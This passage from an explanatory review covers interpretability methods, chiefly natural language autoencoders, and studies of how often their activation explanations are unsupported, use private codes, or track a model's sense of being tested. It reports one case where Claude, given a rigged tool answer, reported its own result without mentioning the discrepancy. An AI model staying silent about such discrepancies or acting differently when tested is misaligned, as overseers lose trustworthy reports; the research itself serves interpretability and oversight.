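Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

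They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits, but that the circuits differ between the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

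Such a comparison could save work, because an explanation of a small model might also apply to a larger one. But the comparison doesn't supply the explanation or show that an existing one is right. Sun and Toneva also relied on earlier circuit studies to decide which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia they could safely change.

Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence also needs limits on alignment maps. If every map were allowed, the theorem from Sutter and colleagues would imply that nearly all networks for a task implement every algorithm, and all interpretations would be equivalent. Even with limits, Sun and Toneva don't expect a network to have only one correct interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of description. The most detailed interpretation is the circuit itself, which is accurate but no easier to understand.

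### What a high score needs beside it

A high IIA is more informative if the researcher also reports how complex the map was and how the score changes with simpler maps. If only a complex map succeeds, the map itself may be doing the computation attributed to the network. A linear map is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't rule out dormant pathways, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear. Swapping the whole component is an easy additional check. If swapping one direction has an effect but swapping the whole component doesn't, the direction probably doesn't carry the variable on ordinary text.

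Repeating the search on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score the map can produce without any learned algorithm. If a map scores 95% on the trained network and 90% on the untrained one, the 95% is weak evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm. It would be much stronger evidence if the untrained score were 50%. The control has to use the same kind of map and the same amount of training data, because a smaller search could fail for reasons unrelated to the network.

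Held-out inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could memorise. New sentences weren't enough in the Pythia experiment, because the map had been trained on the same names. A fair test of a claim about facts would leave out any facts used to find the direction.

The researcher should also test rival algorithms with the same search and the same kind of map. One useful rival is an algorithm that returns the source's answer, since a location near the output can pass many swaps by holding that answer. Only pairs for which the algorithms predict different outputs can distinguish them, like the pair that separated o4 from the final answer in the six-token rule.

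## How much of an activation survives in a sentence about it?

Researchers can test a proposed algorithm because it predicts what a network will do when they swap internal states. A description in ordinary English is easier to read but often too vague to test. Researchers have long used such descriptions to label single features, and more recently have trained language models to describe whole activations.

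### Labels for single features

The usual way to label a feature is to show a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, OpenAI researchers automated this for GPT-2's neurons in 2023 and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activation on other text. They warned that a label could score well by describing something that tends to accompany what the neuron detects, and then fail on different data.

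A feature's strongest examples also reveal little about its weaker activations. The "time" feature described earlier responds mainly to words like "today", but also weakly to "Republican" and "Democrat". Its strongest examples would suggest the label "words about time", and that label would get a perfect score in a test on the same kind of example.

Recent studies therefore sample the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) sorts a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. If political words filled the weakest group, someone using the label "words about time" would miss 5 of the 20 examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negative examples, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)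 has a language model predict from the label how strongly each text activates the feature.

A label can pass tests on existing texts and still fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which stayed inactive on every new text meant to activate them. For three of them, this may be because the relevant words came at the very start of the new texts. According to *FADE* (2025), some labels are bad because a concept, such as the line break, never appears in the texts used for labelling. Supernode labels can inherit all these faults, since people and models often write them from feature labels.

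### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at one position in one text, whereas a feature label describes one feature wherever it occurs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it encodes the activation as English text rather than as a list of feature values.

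An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, called an explanation.
- The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that the original activation came from, followed by a learned linear step.

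The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7.

Plain copies of the model don't work. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and summarize what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

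The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor turns them back into activations, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructor keeps training on these explanations at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations.

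The reconstruction reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the variance explained went up. But the finished NLAs seem to rely on ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

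Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an explanation captures something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations. The researchers then scaled the difference between them and added it to the model's own activation at the line break.

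When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in Opus 4.6.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token. This edit produced more odd answers than a random change to the activation. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so it seems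 to have affected an earlier step. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Three standards for a true claim

These edits test the effect of changing an explanation, but most readers want to know whether the explanation is true. "True" can mean three things here, which the sentence about Dallas illustrates.

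| Standard | Example of a claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the input | The text mentions Dallas | Read the text |
| True of the activation | The activation represents Texas | Look for Texas in the activation, for example with a probe |
| True of its causal role | The model uses Texas to arrive at "Austin" | Replace Texas with another state and see whether the answer changes |

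A claim can meet one standard and fail another. The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the Dallas sentence, so someone checking explanations against the text alone might reject a correct claim about the activation. Conversely, an activation from the tenth page of a document may hold no information about a name on the first page. And as the probing results showed, a network can hold information that it doesn't use.

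The first standard is the easiest to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compare claims in the Opus 4.6 explanations with the text. Zhang and Turner give the results in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (2026). 64% of claims about the text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were.

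False claims usually fit the theme of the text. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an explanation from the carrot couplet included the invented quotation "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for their themes. They trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true.

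### Mostly unsupported, but still informative

In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). They used a language model as the judge. In one test, it compared each claim in an explanation with the source text. In others, it used only the explanation to answer questions about the text or to pick the true continuation from ten options.

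| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both wrong and useful. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the performer's real name. The explanation gave three wrong answers for the real name: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. But a reader could still tell that the text was giving someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", like the correct one.

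The explanations also convey more than the topic. Lek and colleagues made pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. Early in training, the judge was typically two to three times as likely to give the correct answer with the explanation of the right text as with the explanation of the other text. A few hundred training steps later, it was about 3 to 11 times as likely, depending on the model.

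Unsupported claims became more common over the same training. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, so better reconstruction did not make explanations more accurate in either study.

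The figures in the table concern only support from the text. They may count some correct claims about what a model had inferred as unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that explanations can contain such information. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about an author, such as their native language. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the author's text. The explanations had apparently brought out something that the model had detected but couldn't report when asked directly. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were there for a more capable reader.)

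### Good reconstruction from false statements

Zhang and Turner tested how much true statements matter for reconstruction. They trained one NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B in the usual way. For another, they had Claude begin with statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

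| | Started on normal summaries | Started on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although hardly any of its claims were true. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate about the text, even as its reconstructions improved.

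A few true words may carry much of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of a snippet correctly, even when told to make everything false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67. False claims may also carry information if they vary with the subject. If false statements about textiles tend to mention fishing villages and those about cooking tend to mention something else, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two subjects apart.

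Training did remove words that carried no information. In another experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because explanations have a length limit and the sentence was the same for every activation. There is no such pressure to remove a false claim that helps distinguish one activation from another.

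These results come from one small model and a fairly small training set. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims, although it explained less of the variance (0.61).

### Which claims does the reconstruction need?

If reconstruction confirmed an explanation's claims, changing a claim should make the reconstruction worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on the released Qwen 2.5 7B NLA by altering one specific claim at a time. The reconstruction score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match, and the unaltered explanations averaged 0.84.

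Suppose an explanation mentions a compass, and changing "compass" to "mirror" lowers the reconstruction score from 0.84 to 0.83. The reconstruction then hardly depends on which object the explanation names. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control test where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Repetition can also hide a claim's contribution. If an explanation mentions a king twice, changing one mention may have little effect because the other remains.

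When one language model wrote the edits, almost a third changed more than the intended claim, which made the grounded share look about seven times as large as it was. Dingeto used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Larger changes to the explanations showed what the score does depend on:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
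| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

Few specific claims in the explanation matter individually, but its content words together matter a great deal, as expected if the reconstructor mainly uses the overall meaning. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activation only about a third as well as its general meaning. Many of the missing details were therefore probably not in the activation in a form that a simple reader could extract, and the verbalizer invented details in their place.

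### When false words become a code

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on artificial stories, where the correct description is always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94.

Changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 and 0.11, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had apparently learned to use the false words as signals. The explanation also included the false claim that Mia goes on to paint. In the story she juggles, but this comes after the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it. Changing "paint" still lowered the score by 0.14.

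Dingeto calls such words private codes, and found them in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's explanations. For the parts of the story with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

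Nobody has shown that the released NLAs use codes of this kind. The successful paraphrase tests are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but they can't rule out the kind in Mia's story, because a paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study rather than the NLA. While the model trains, extra linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count towards its loss:

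total loss = next-token loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the classifiers matter. The model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In the artificial stories, new probes could then read these facts perfectly, and newly trained NLAs output them correctly without codes. The explanation of Mia's story now included the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by about 0.33.

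The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and tested whether an NLA could identify which of them had occurred just before the activation. Of the words it listed, 44% were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP, but it listed only 29% of the chosen words that were present. New probes recovered much more, so most of the remaining loss occurred when the verbalizer put the activation into words.

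RECAP covers only facts that someone has chosen in advance, and using it on a finished model requires more training. Its effect mostly disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. Even when it works, it meets only the second standard. In Dingeto's tests, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model apparently made little use of the facts even though they were readable.

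### Rewarding more than the best guess

Lek and colleagues instead tried to improve the reward. They point out that in an ordinary NLA, information earns no reward if it leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but the reconstructor must still make a single guess of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess does better in either case, so the explanation doesn't reduce the average error.

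An alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from a copy of the activation, using the explanation as a guide. Suppose the true activation points right, (1, 0), but the noisy copy leaves right and up equally likely and rules out other directions. Without an explanation, the best estimate is halfway between right and up, (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. If the explanation says "horizontal", that rules out up, so the estimate becomes (1, 0) and the error falls to zero.

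The reward adds up such errors over many levels of noise. With very little noise, the reconstructor doesn't need the explanation, and with almost nothing but noise, it is back to making a single guess. Information like "horizontal" can help at the levels in between.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
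|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had fewer writing faults. But most of their claims still lacked support, and the new reward doesn't check them against the text. The example with four directions explains why Flow-NLA can reward more information, but not why the verbalizer would express it in true sentences. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the improvement.

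A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds as usual, with some extra inputs. They then added 50 rounds in which Claude rewarded correct claims about the text and its likely continuation, and penalised false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that they less often mentioned concepts injected into the model's activations.

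When the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a text announcing a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy made fewer errors but conveyed less, describing an "academic event or presentation" in a "likely university setting".

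Longer training had mixed effects even without this reward. Scores on every test Bazzani and Mossing used improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving.

### Identifying a state without explaining its role

Accurate claims about the text wouldn't show what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't show this either, because an explanation only has to identify the activation for reconstruction to succeed.

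They imagine an explanation with two parts: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second won't affect the score. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class won't affect it either, as long as the new words don't move the reconstruction. In practice, the second part may well affect the score, but the reward then depends on where the words move the reconstruction, not on whether they describe the activation's role correctly.

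Šekrst and Geld do not think the experiment with rewards and penalties answers this objection. Changing a claim about what Claude was responding to also changed its answers, but they argue that this evidence came from intervening on the model, and that the reconstruction score contributed nothing to it. They also think the result fits several descriptions of the edited state, which might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

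Evidence about whether a model represents that it is being tested is ambiguous in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations for Opus 4.6 referred to testing more often on test prompts than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Strengthening a direction associated with being tested also made these references more common. These results suggest that the explanations track a real difference inside the model. But the results would be much the same if the model represented only that a prompt looks artificial, and not that it is being tested.

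NLAs also gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone when people or models tried to predict how a change to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite this result from a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

An explanation can still suggest a causal claim for researchers to test by other means. In one case, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code-running tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, as features for the earlier answer outweighed those for the tool's answer.

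Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. They would list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and treat each claim about its role as a hypothesis until it passed a test. Researchers could first edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, they could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.
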